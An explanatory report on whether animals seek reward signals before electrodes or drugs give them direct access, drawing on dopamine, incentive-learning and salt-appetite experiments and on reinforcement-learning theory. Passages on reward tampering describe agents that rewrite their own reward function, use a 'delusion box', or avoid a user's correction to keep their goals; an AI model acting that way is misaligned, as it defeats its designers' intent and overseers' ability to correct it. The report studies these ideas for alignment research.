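# Whether animals seek reward signals before electrodes or drugs give them direct access

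## What it would mean for an animal to seek a reward signal

In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner, working at McGill University, found that a rat will work to receive weak electric currents in certain parts of its brain. Olds (1958) reported in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that one rat pressed a pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats and monkeys with unlimited access to stimulants such as cocaine will similarly dose themselves until they lose a dangerous amount of weight or die. But nobody knows of a rat that sought such a current before receiving one.

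Animals may pursue food, water and mates, and have no interest in the brain event these trigger until an electrode or a drug gives them direct access to it. Or they may pursue that brain event from the start, but have almost no natural way to get it except by eating, drinking and mating. An ordinary rat with no electrode in its head would behave the same way in either case.

The question matters to the debate on AI because developers train many systems with a numerical reward, and some researchers expect a capable system to end up pursuing the number instead of the task. Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend), has argued that training with reward does not automatically have this result. Animals are the other large class of learners in which researchers can check whether it does.

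### Reward signals and the routes to them

Take a hungry rat that noses under a board and finds a seed. The seed is a natural reward: a thing in the world, such as food, water or a mate, that normally triggers the reward signal. The reward signal itself is the event in the rat's brain that strengthens the behaviour leading to it, so that the rat becomes more likely to look under boards. (In a machine, a number does the same job.)

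Direct access means triggering the reward signal without the natural reward, as an electrode or a drug can. First contact is the first time an individual receives the signal through direct access. Before first contact, a grown rat has already received the signal from many meals, but never by this route. Olds suspected that his currents excited the same cells that food and sex normally excite.

An animal seeks a reward signal unprompted if it acts to obtain the signal through an available route before it has had any contact with that route. The action has to be aimed at the signal, because an animal can also stumble on a route without looking for it.

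### Dopamine and prediction error

The best-studied candidate for the reward signal in mammals is a short burst of activity in neurons of the midbrain that release the chemical dopamine. According to Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, these bursts track a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. In the usual formula, the error at time *t* is

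$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that arrives at that moment, $V_t$ is the total future reward expected at that moment, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner shifts its expectation $V_t$ by a fraction of the error. Suppose a thirsty monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1 unit when it expected nothing. The error is 1, and the dopamine neurons fire a burst. If a tone reliably comes before the juice, the expectation at the moment of delivery climbs towards 1 and the error there falls to 0. The burst now comes at the tone, because the tone itself is a surprise. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −1 and firing drops below its normal rate. The errors change what the monkey expects from tones and juice, and the calculation does not require it to know that it has dopamine neurons or to want anything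 from them.

There is good evidence that the bursts cause learning. An animal that already expects food after a tone normally learns little about a light later added to the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which artificially stimulating rats' dopamine neurons was enough to make the rats learn about the added cue.

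The theory is nonetheless in dispute. Dudhabhate and Costa count the resemblance between dopamine activity and prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they think the field is probably moving towards a much-revised theory or a different one. Even in the monkey recordings that launched the idea, only 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons fitted it, and later work has linked dopamine to learning that involves no reward. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) report that mice learned that a tone predicted sugar water after about 94 pairings when the pairings came a minute apart, and after about 9 when they came ten minutes apart. The total training time was the same, which the standard theory does not predict. These disputes concern what dopamine neurons compute. They do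 not affect the finding that animals repeat actions that artificially activate those neurons, and this report defines a reward signal by that effect on behaviour.

### Learning, wanting and pleasure

"Reward" covers several things, both in ordinary speech and in much of science. The review *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* applies the word to anything that can promote learning, induce approach or trigger positive emotions, among other effects. These effects usually occur together, but Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, argue that reward has at least three distinct components: learning (the associations and predictions an animal forms), "wanting" (the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on the animal) and "liking" (the pleasure of getting it).

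Facial reactions to taste are a reasonable proxy for pleasure in rats. Rats, monkeys and human infants all lick their lips or stick out their tongues rhythmically when they taste something sweet, and gape when they taste something bitter. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) looks back on experiments in which researchers destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But they still made the normal "liking" faces when an experimenter put a sweet solution into their mouths, and they could learn to dislike the taste. So the rats had stopped pursuing rewards but could still feel pleasure and do at least some learning.

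Conversely, amphetamine injected into the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine, makes a rat work harder for sugar when a sugar cue appears, without increasing its "liking" of sugar. People can show a similar separation. In one study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users chose between a button that delivered a very low dose of cocaine and one that delivered salt water. They said both were worthless placebos but still pressed the cocaine button more.

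Learning is also distinct from wanting. When a lever slides into a cage shortly before food arrives, some rats approach the lever and gnaw at it, while others go straight to the food tray. The lever predicts the food equally well for both groups. Berridge and colleagues conclude that a cue can predict a reward without attracting the animal.

A rat's furious pressing of a pedal is therefore evidence of wanting, but only weak evidence of pleasure. Berridge and colleagues put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary desire, which involves an explicit expectation of some future outcome. "Wanting" attaches to things that innately attract the animal, or to cues it has learned to associate with them. Before the first pulse, a pedal wired to an electrode is neither. If they are right, "wanting" could explain why a rat goes back to the pedal, but it could hardly explain why a rat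 would seek out the current before ever receiving it. That would take something closer to ordinary desire, or an inborn attraction to some feature of the route to the current.

### Four behaviours that look alike

Several different behaviours could be called "seeking reward", and most of the confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

The most common case is an animal pursuing food that happens to trigger the signal. The rat looking under the board wants a seed. Past reward signals help explain why it looks there, but it does not follow that it wants the signal. *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, a philosophical paper, makes the same distinction for people. On one view, people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the avoidance of pain. On the other, people may ultimately desire many things, and pleasure and pain only strengthen or weaken those desires.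 The paper defends the second view. If that view is true of an animal, all its desires could result from reward without any of them being a desire for reward.

Animals also return to a drug after trying it. They may by then be seeking the reward signal itself, but the first dose could already have strengthened whatever they did to get it, just as eating a seed would. We would therefore expect heavy drug use after a first dose whether or not the animal had any interest in the signal beforehand.

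Animals much more rarely, if ever, try a new route to the signal before any contact with it. An example would be a rat that has never received a pulse but presses a pedal wired to its brain in order to get one. The question is about this behaviour, which is unprompted seeking.

Finally, an animal might act because it represents the signal itself, meaning that it has some idea of the internal event, as distinct from the food or the drug, and chooses what will bring that event about. Such a representation would be the most natural explanation of unprompted seeking, but it could just as well develop after the animal has had direct access to the signal. A person who has taken a drug many times, for example, may take it again for the feeling. Evidence that experienced users represent a drug's effect therefore does not show that they sought that effect before they first took the drug.

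Animals want some things before experiencing them. The post *wanting and liking*, on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of sex: humans and other animals typically develop a sexual drive before their first sexual encounter, sometimes without knowing what sex is. This is a good counterexample to the idea that all wanting requires prior experience. But mates are a natural reward, so natural selection could build in an attraction to them, whereas the laboratory rat's ancestors never encountered electrodes. An animal could therefore have an inborn drive towards mates and still be indifferent to the reward signal itself.

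### What a fair test needs

The main difficulty in testing whether a rat seeks the reward signal itself is that, before a surgeon implants an electrode, the rat has almost no way to get the signal except through natural rewards. The only exceptions are the occasional intoxicating plant or fermenting fruit. A rat with a strong interest in the signal would therefore behave much like a rat with none, so the fact that nobody has seen rats searching for electrodes is very weak evidence about what rats want.

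A fair test has to meet three conditions:

- There is an available route: the animal is able to trigger the reward signal by some means other than the natural reward.
- The animal has had no earlier contact with that route, including through pulses or doses that an experimenter gave it.
- There is a control for accidental or exploratory behaviour.

These three conditions are the standard for judging every experiment and field observation that might bear on the question.

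Experimenters often get an animal started with free stimulation or a free dose, which they call priming. The ban on earlier contact excludes whatever the animal does next, because it is returning to something it has already had. The ban also excludes the original discovery. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), the experimenter applied the first shocks with a hand-held button, and Olds then noticed that the rat kept going back to the place where it had received the last one.

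The control matters because rats investigate nearly everything. Olds found that his animals stepped on a pedal about 25 times in their first hour even with no current, because the pedal lay where a rat would tread on it when looking out of the box. A rat that discovers the current this way was not seeking it. A better comparison would add a second object that is as new and as easy to reach as the pedal but not connected to the signal. If animals favoured the pedal before receiving a single pulse, curiosity and accidental steps could not explain the difference.

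To show whether an animal seeks a reward signal before it has direct access, a test must give the animal some clue about how to get the signal. Suppose a cage has two identical levers and only one works the electrode. Until the first pulse, a rat cannot tell them apart, so it would choose at random even if it badly wanted the signal. The clue could be the sight of another rat at the lever or a resemblance to a route the rat already knows, but it must not itself give direct access to the signal. A person can read that a drug produces euphoria and decide to try it. Giving rats a clue is harder, and the clue may attract them for other reasons. For example, a rat that drinks a drug dissolved in sugar water may simply like sugar.

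Positive and negative results are therefore not equally informative. If animals repeatedly chose the connected route before first contact, and a good control ruled out taste, novelty and convenience, that would be strong evidence of unprompted seeking. If they didn't choose it, that would count against unprompted seeking only to the extent that they had a clue they could use.

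## Learning theory: how a reward never yet received can affect choice

In a hypothetical example, a learner chooses between two options. "Work", which stands for foraging and other ordinary ways of getting a reward signal, gives 1 unit of reward each time. "Button", which stands for direct access, such as a pedal wired to an electrode, gives 10. The learner starts without knowing how much reward either option gives.

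### Learning from stored values

A model-free learner keeps a score for each action, based on how the action has turned out so far, and favours the action with the highest score. Researchers call this score the action's value and write it *Q*. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* defines it as the learner's estimate of the total future reward that follows the action. In this example each round stands alone, so the value is just an estimate of what one round pays. After each round, the learner updates the value of the action it took:

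$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Here $r$ is the reward received, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new result moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error without the future-reward term. Bech and colleagues trace this kind of rule to Bush and Mosteller's early models of animal learning, in which reward strengthens the association between a stimulus and an action.

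Suppose both values start at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the learner begins with work. Q(work) rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. After 20 rounds it is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 0.88. Q(button) is still 0, and would be even if the button gave a reward of 10,000 units, because the learner updates only the values of actions it has taken.

Suppose the learner then presses the button by accident. Q(button) rises to 0 + 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 1.0, which is above Q(work) at 0.88, so the learner now prefers the button. Its next two presses raise Q(button) to 1.9 and 2.71. One press would have reversed the preference however long the learner had worked beforehand, because Q(work) approaches 1 but never reaches it. If the button's reward were only 5, however, one press would raise Q(button) to just 0.5, and the learner would go back to work.

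Most real tasks take several steps, and more elaborate versions of the rule pass value backwards from a reward to the events that led up to it. A tone that comes before juice acquires a value of its own in this way, but only if the learner has received the juice.

The learner in the example also treats the button as unrelated to everything else it knows, which a real animal wouldn't do. A rat that has earned food by pressing levers may well press a new lever because the habit carries over to similar objects. It would be just as likely to press a new lever that was connected to nothing.

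### Exploration

A purely greedy learner always takes the action with the highest current value. If it starts with work, Q(work) is above 0 after one round and Q(button) is not, so it never presses. (If it had happened to start with the button, it would never have worked.)

The simplest remedy is to make some choices at random. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) describe one such rule, called ε-greedy, in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. With *m* actions available, the learner takes the one it currently estimates to be best with probability 1 − ε + ε/*m*, and each of the others with probability ε/*m*. If our learner chooses at random between its two actions on 5% of rounds, it presses the button on 2.5% of all rounds, so the first press comes after about 40 rounds on average. By chance, 36% of such learners would still not have pressed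 it after 40 rounds, and 8% after 100.

Two is also a very small number of actions to choose from. With 1,000, the first press would take 20,000 rounds on average. If reaching the signal required five particular steps in a row, each with a 2.5% chance, about one attempt in 100 million would succeed. Researchers remove most of this difficulty when they put a pedal where a rat is likely to step.

Another way to encourage exploration is to start with values that are much too high. Suppose both values start at 20. One round of work drops Q(work) to 20 + 0.1 × (1 − 20) = 18.1, so the learner tries the button next. The button's reward is also lower than its starting value, so Q(button) falls to 19. The learner keeps switching as the values fall, but after at most eight rounds of work it chooses only the button.

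High starting values are better understood as a crude form of curiosity than as eagerness for the larger reward. If a third option had paid nothing, its value would also have started at 20, and the learner would have tried it just as early. Animals have good reason to be curious. Bech and colleagues point out that food and water can be very sparse in nature, which makes it hard to learn from them alone, and that researchers have therefore proposed curiosity, surprise and novelty as additional learning signals. Curiosity can easily lead an animal to its first contact with a reward, but this does not count as unprompted seeking of that reward.

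### The conditions of the convergence proofs

Mathematicians have proved that some learners of this kind end up with the best possible policy, which in our example means pressing the button every time. The proofs rely on conditions that are very hard to meet, so they do not show that every animal or machine that learns from reward will eventually find the button.

Singh and colleagues set out these conditions for Q-learning, a version of the update rule for tasks with many steps. The main one is that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. They also assume that it can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. A purely greedy learner fails the main condition and in general will not find the best policy, but it can still become very good at its task. Singh and colleagues note that the best backgammon program of the time had learned without explicit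 exploration.

One reason the learner must try every action repeatedly is that a single result can mislead. Suppose the button gives a reward of 100 on one press in ten and nothing on the others, which is still 10 on average. Nine times out of ten, the first press leaves Q(button) at 0 and the learner returns to work. It has to keep pressing to learn the average. In longer tasks, the value of an action also depends on what the learner does afterwards. This changes as it learns, so early results go out of date.

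A learner can meet the condition of trying every action infinitely often even if it explores less and less. Singh and colleagues show that it is enough to choose at random with probability *c*/*n* on the *n*th visit to a state, where *c* is between 0 and 1. With two actions and *c* = 0.5, random choices would lead the learner to press the button about 3.6 times on average in the first million rounds. It would press the button infinitely many times over an infinite lifetime, but a rat lives for only two or three years.

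Animals can also die, so some of their mistakes are permanent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examine what it would take for a learner to become optimal in any environment that a computer could simulate, including dangerous ones. They prove that such a learner must try everything over and over. If it gave up on some action after 50 attempts, it would never become optimal in a possible world that matches everything it has seen so far but where the 51st attempt brings maximal reward forever.

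But some of the things the learner tries may be fatal. If each attempt at a dangerous action carries at least some fixed chance of death, the chance of surviving shrinks towards zero as the attempts add up. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the learner will almost certainly be destroyed, unless it first loses the ability to do anything that could destroy it. Their proof assumes that the real world does not offer near-maximal reward forever. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing out. An animal that kept eating every new berry and stepping off every cliff would not live long either, so the animals we can study have left a great deal untried.

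Leaving things untried can even be the best way to pursue reward. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an uncertain one that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts by believing there is a 50% chance that this change never comes. At first, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of about 0.59, against 0.5 for always taking the safe action, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% confident that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops.

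That agent cares only about reward. An animal could likewise care strongly about its reward signal and still never test a route to it, if it had too little reason to think the route would work. We can therefore learn little from the convergence proofs about what animals will do in practice. Turner makes a similar point about the training of AI systems.

### Two planners that know about the button

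The learner described so far could find out about the button only by pressing it. A model-based learner can predict the result without pressing it, because it learns where each action leads and how much reward to expect there. It then chooses by comparing its predictions. Rats seem to be capable of something like this. In a 1929 experiment, rats wandered through a maze that contained no food. When food later appeared at the end, they quickly caught up with rats that had always found food there, which suggests that they had learned the layout without any reward.

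Suppose two planners have never pressed the button, but both correctly predict that pressing it would produce 10 units of reward and get no work done.

The "reward planner" scores each plan by the reward it predicts. Pressing the button scores 10 and working scores 1, so it presses at once. It would still press if it assigned only a 20% chance to the button being connected, because the expected reward would be 2. It would choose work only if it put the chance below 10%.

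*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a more general argument of this kind by Ring and Orseau. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations, including its reward. An agent that maximises reward uses the box because it predicts a constant reward of 1, the maximum, if it does, and a lower average if it doesn't. The paper cautions that such arguments, though stated formally, are not complete proofs.

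The "work planner" has learned to value completed work, such as seeds found or parts assembled, and it scores plans by how much work they get done. It correctly predicts that pressing the button would produce a larger reward signal, but that prediction does not affect the score. Pressing the button gets no work done and scores 0, so the planner keeps working.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make this contrast precise. A standard agent chooses actions to maximise

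$$\sum_{t} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world at time *t* and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at that time. If the agent can change the reward function, it may raise the total by doing so. The alternative is to score every future state by the reward function in force now, at time *k*:

$$\sum_{t} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Changing the reward function tomorrow does nothing to improve this score.

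They illustrate the difference with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the mistake. Two tiles also switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them. A standard agent does best by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting everything. An agent that uses its current reward function leaves the tiles alone.

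If the agent takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user as well as the tiles and goes on collecting rocks. If it ignores this effect, it still avoids the tiles but accepts the correction and collects diamonds. A work planner might therefore go out of its way to avoid the button, as a person might refuse an addictive drug (an example Turner also uses).

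These results hold only under certain assumptions. One is that the reward function scores states of the world and attaches no value to its own settings. Another is that the reward function has no direct effect on the world. This would fail if, for example, an agent could convince others that it will cooperate by changing its own goals. For animals, the first assumption is the important one. The work planner ignores the button only because its values are about work, and it might press the button if it also valued the reward signal.

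### How credit assignment shapes what a planner values

Whether an animal resembles the reward planner or the work planner depends on what it has learned to value. After a reward, a learner has to decide which of its earlier thoughts and actions to strengthen, a problem known as credit assignment. Bech and colleagues explain that this is hard for a brain because the reward arrives after the action that earned it, and in the meantime the animal has moved about and taken in sights, sounds and smells, any of which might have mattered.

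In one account, an unexpected reward releases dopamine in the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. The dopamine strengthens certain connections that were active just before the reward arrived. When a rat finds a seed under a board, those connections probably carry information about the board, the smell of the seed and the movement of the rat's head. To learn to treat the reward signal as a goal in itself, the rat would need some representation of the signal that was active at the right moment.

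*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an online essay on how such learners acquire desires, gives several reasons why a planner might never come to want its reward signal:

- Credit may go mainly to whatever comes slightly before the prediction error. The reward signal itself arrives too late.
- Whatever predicts the reward first tends to keep the credit. A child learns that candy predicts certain reward signals. Years later, she learns that activity in certain neurons predicts them too. By then the candy already predicts the reward, so there is little error left to make the neural activity attractive.
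- Learning may favour simple sensory predictors, such as a sweet taste, over abstract ideas.

The point about candy is the most persuasive, because it resembles the well-established finding that animals learn little about a light added to a tone that already predicts food. It also means that knowing about a reward signal is not enough to make an animal want it. These arguments are theoretical, though, and the essay's author admits some confusion about how the bias towards simple predictors works in the brain.

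The essay does not rule out a desire for the signal either. A person may sometimes be thinking about the reward itself when an unexpected reward arrives, and that thought will get some of the credit. The essay therefore distinguishes between weak and strong drives towards wireheading, which means triggering one's own reward signal directly instead of achieving what it normally tracks. Someone with a weak drive wants more reward, other things being equal, while someone with a strong drive wants only reward. The essay suggests that nearly all people have at most the weak drive.

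But even a weak drive for the reward signal might be enough to make an animal choose direct access. Suppose the work planner scores a round of work at 1 and each unit of reward signal at *w*. Working, which yields one unit of signal, scores 1 + *w*, and pressing, which yields ten, scores 10*w*. The planner presses if *w* is greater than 1/9. So if direct access produces a much stronger signal than ordinary life, even an animal that cares mostly about food could choose it, provided the animal knew what direct access would do.

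*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* observes that stored values and model-based predictions of how good a reward will be are both often based on past experience of that reward. Animals can sometimes go beyond this experience. According to *Reward Bases*, rats that suddenly became short of salt were immediately attracted to a cue for a salty solution they had previously found unpleasant. Those rats had already tasted the salt, however, while a rat facing its first pedal has no comparable experience of an electric current in its brain.

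### What each learner predicts

The learners differ most clearly if we add a dummy button that does nothing.

| Learner | Connected button, before first contact | Dummy button |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, values start at 0, begins with work | Never presses | Never presses |
| Same, with some random choices | Presses now and then | Presses equally often |
| Greedy, values start very high | Presses early | Presses equally early |
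| Reward planner that knows what both buttons do | Presses at once | Does not press |
| Reward planner that cannot tell them apart | Treats both alike | Treats both alike |
| Work planner with no desire for the signal | No reason to press | No reason to press |

Only a planner that values the reward signal and has some information about how to get it will seek it unprompted. If animals treated the two buttons alike, they might be model-free learners, planners that value only food, or planners that strongly value the signal but don't know where to get it.

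After first contact, these differences largely disappear, and all the learners may end up pressing the button thousands of times. The model-free learner switches to the button because one press has raised its value above that of work. The reward planner has now learned where the reward is. The work planner is likely to change too. Even if it could already predict that the button produced 10 units of reward, it had learned to value pressing at 0, so an accidental press still produces a large prediction error. That error raises the value of the button and of pressing it, and the planner starts to pursue something it had previously ignored.

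## Experiments on wanting something not yet experienced as good

A rat that wanted an electric pulse in its brain before ever receiving one would be wanting something it had not yet experienced as good. Psychologists have used food, drink and salt to test whether animals can do this. Because these are natural rewards, the experiments can show whether rats have any mechanism that might allow them to seek direct access to the reward signal, but not whether they do seek it.

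The results seem to conflict. Rats that press a lever for food behave as if they don't know the food is better when they are hungry until they have eaten it in that state. But rats that have only ever found strong salt disgusting will rush towards a cue for salt the first time their bodies run short of sodium.

### Rats that had to taste the reward first

In 1992 Bernard Balleine reported on rats that had learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while they were well fed. He then made them hungry and let them press again. They pressed more only if they had also eaten the new food while hungry, as Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) explain in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*.

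The lever delivered no food during this test. If it had, the hungry rats would have learned how good the food now tasted, and the ordinary update rule would soon have made them press more. Withholding the food let Balleine measure how much the rats valued it before any such learning.

He found the same pattern in reverse. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes how he gave some rats food pellets when they were not hungry, and gave others none. All the rats then learned to press for pellets while hungry. After training, half of each group could eat freely and the other half stayed hungry. Among the rats that could eat freely, those that had never eaten the pellets on a full stomach kept pressing as fast as the hungry rats, but those that had eaten them on a full stomach slowed down.

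Psychologists call this incentive learning: an animal learns how good an outcome is by experiencing it in the relevant bodily state.

Lopez and colleagues repeated the experiment with thirst, using 32 rats. For six days the rats alternated daily between thirst and free access to water. The drink they would later work for was a flavoured solution of sugar or maltodextrin, a carbohydrate. Half the rats tried it on thirsty days and half on free-water days. All then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that drink. Next, half of each group drank as much water as they liked, and every rat had 30 minutes with a lever that delivered nothing. In a later session the lever delivered the drink again. The table gives presses as a percentage of those in the last training session.

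| First tried the drink while | Tested while | Presses with no drink | Presses once the drink returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% | 71% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% | 77% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% | 96% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% | 85% |

In the test without a drink, only the rats in the first row pressed significantly less than the others. The rats in the second row were no longer thirsty either, but they had never tried the drink in that state and kept pressing for it. Once the drink returned, both groups that were not thirsty pressed less, relative to their training, than the thirsty ones. The drink was worth less to both groups, but the rats in the second row had to taste it while not thirsty to learn this.

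In a further experiment, 36 rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. Each rat had tried one drink while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they cut back mainly on the action that earned the drink they had tried while not thirsty. So they remembered which action produced which drink, and lacked only an up-to-date value for the other drink.

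Lopez and Paredes-Olay then reversed the thirst experiment, training 28 rats to press a lever for a drink while they had plenty of water. When the rats were later thirsty and the lever no longer delivered the drink, only those that had previously tasted it while thirsty pressed more. Once the lever delivered the drink again, the two thirsty groups did not differ significantly. The rats that had held back worked readily for the drink as soon as they had tasted it while thirsty, so they were not indifferent to it.

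These rats could not correctly predict how good even a familiar drink would be in a new bodily state. An animal can therefore fail to pursue something it would value highly, even when it knows how to get it. A rat that knows a pedal delivers a pulse might not press it unless it also has some reason to expect the pulse to be good. The reward planner would face the same problem, since it presses the button only if it predicts a large reward.

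Young rats may need this kind of experience even to start looking for food or water, though few needs are older than hunger and thirst. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) cites research in which rat pups deprived of food did not look for it unless they had previously eaten while deprived, and the same was true of water.

The lever experiments were small, with seven or eight rats in each group, but the pattern has held for hunger and thirst and in both directions. The online essay *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* describes one exception. When other researchers used weaker sugar water, thirsty rats worked for it without having tried it while thirsty. Balleine and his colleague Anthony Dickinson got the same result with weak sugar water. They suggested that it tastes much like plain water, which the rats had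 drunk when thirsty all their lives. So an animal can value something new if it is similar enough to something it already knows to be good.

### Rats that rushed towards a disgusting salt

Sodium is useful for testing inborn wants because laboratory rats get plenty of it in their food. An experimenter can make a rat short of sodium and be fairly confident that the rat has never been in that state before.

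In 1968 Krieckhaus and Wolf published experiments in which rats learned how to get sodium when they did not need it, according to *Ingestive Classics*, a series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior. When the rats first became short of sodium, they worked harder to get it, even though there was no salt in the test. Rats also remember where they found salt. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, Stouffer and White (2005) let rats drink salt solution in one compartment and water in another. With both drinks removed, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. When the experimenters switched which group was deprived, the preferences reversed.

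These rats might have found the salt mildly pleasant from the start. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge ruled this out by using a solution that rats find revolting. For *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), they squirted 9% salt water, about three times as salty as the sea, into the mouths of 12 rats through a tube. Just before each squirt, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came out before a squirt of sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The squirts came whatever the rats did.

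The rats quickly learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the bodily signals of sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers again without the squirts.

The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. More than 80% of them also made "liking" faces. The rats were no more attracted to the sugar lever than before, and they still ignored the lever that was followed by nothing, so they had not simply become more excitable.

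The rats tasted the salt in their new state only afterwards. They made about 40 times as many "liking" movements as on any earlier day, and less than half as many disgust reactions. That night they voluntarily drank about 21 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with less than 3 ml normally. When Robinson and Berridge tested them again after five days with free access to salt, the lever had lost most of its attraction.

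A learner that relied on stored values could not have behaved like this. After 50 disgusting squirts, its value for the salt lever would have been firmly negative, and it would have stayed negative until the learner tasted salt and liked it. Robinson and Berridge instead use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, in which the animal's present bodily state can change a cue's pull immediately:

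$$\tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \log\kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $\tilde V(s_t)$ is how strongly the cue attracts the animal now, $r_t$ is the cue's learned value, and $\kappa$ represents the animal's current state. The last term is the discounted value of whatever comes later, which we can set to 0. Suppose the learned value of the salt lever is −2. In the normal state, $\kappa$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so $\tilde V$ is −2 and the lever repels the rat. If sodium shortage raises $\kappa$ to 20, the logarithm is about 3, so $\tilde V$ rises to about +1 and the lever attracts the rat without any new learning.

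The formula describes the reversal but doesn't explain why only the salt lever became more attractive. Robinson and Berridge propose that the lever brought back the rats' memory of saltiness, a taste that animals like when they are short of sodium.

Robinson and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after they have been active, in the brains of 21 other rats. In rats that saw the salt lever while short of sodium, Fos was 1,700% above the level in normal rats in part of the nucleus accumbens, and more than 450% above it in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. Sodium shortage without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer regions. But they don't list a group that saw the salt lever in a normal state, so it is hard to know how much of the activity came from the lever alone. The percentages are also imprecise because the 21 rats were divided among four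 groups.

*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports recordings in which dopamine neurons became less active than usual when normal rats tasted a salty solution. When rats short of sodium tasted it, the neurons' activity peaked even higher than it did for sugar. If Robinson and Berridge's rats responded the same way, the salt had never given them a positive reward signal before the day they rushed towards its cue.

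The main doubt about the salt experiments is whether the rats' need for salt was new to them. The essay on the two experiments points out that the rats may have been slightly short of sodium now and then, and that their ordinary food probably tasted a little salty, so they could have learned that salt is good when they need it. Its author thinks this is less likely than an inborn link, but worth checking.

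### How both results can hold

Balleine's rats pressed a lever to get food, whereas the lever in Robinson and Berridge's experiment only signaled that salt was coming, and gnawing it achieved nothing. In *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, Dickinson and Balleine (1994) argue that two separate processes are involved. A cue for an outcome can motivate an animal that has never had the outcome in its present bodily state. But to judge whether an action is worth taking for that outcome, the animal has to have experienced the outcome in that state.

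Krieckhaus and Wolf's experiments look like a counterexample, because their rats worked for salt the first time they needed it. In 1983 Dickinson and Nicholas tested whether such rats were pressing the lever in order to get salt. In the essay's simplified version of the design, one group could press a lever to open a door to salt water, while a door to plain water opened by itself from time to time. For the other group, pressing opened the door to plain water, and the salt door opened by itself. The experimenters then made all the rats short of sodium, disconnected the lever and shut both doors.

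The two groups pressed equally often, whereas the first group should have pressed more if the rats had been pressing to get salt. Both groups pressed more because they were short of sodium, and more still if they had often tasted salt in training. Being in a place where they had found salt seems to have made the rats generally eager to do something, and pressing the lever was the obvious thing to do. This is good evidence that an inborn need can make an animal perform an action more often without the animal choosing that action as a way to meet the need.

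How close the animal is to the reward also seems to matter. Balleine's rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. Rats that had eaten the food only when hungry kept pressing when they were full, but rarely opened the flap. Rats that had eaten it only when full pressed slowly when they were hungry, but often opened the flap. Both groups therefore adjusted to their new state at the flap but not at the lever. The smell of food at the flap could have explained this, but according to the essay, a follow-up experiment in 1995 confirmed that prior experience matters less for actions with almost immediate results.

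Dickinson noticed something similar in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, felt queasy only when he saw the stalls, and gagged when he put a piece in his mouth. His plan had relied on the value he placed on watermelon before he was sick, although his body already associated the taste with sickness.

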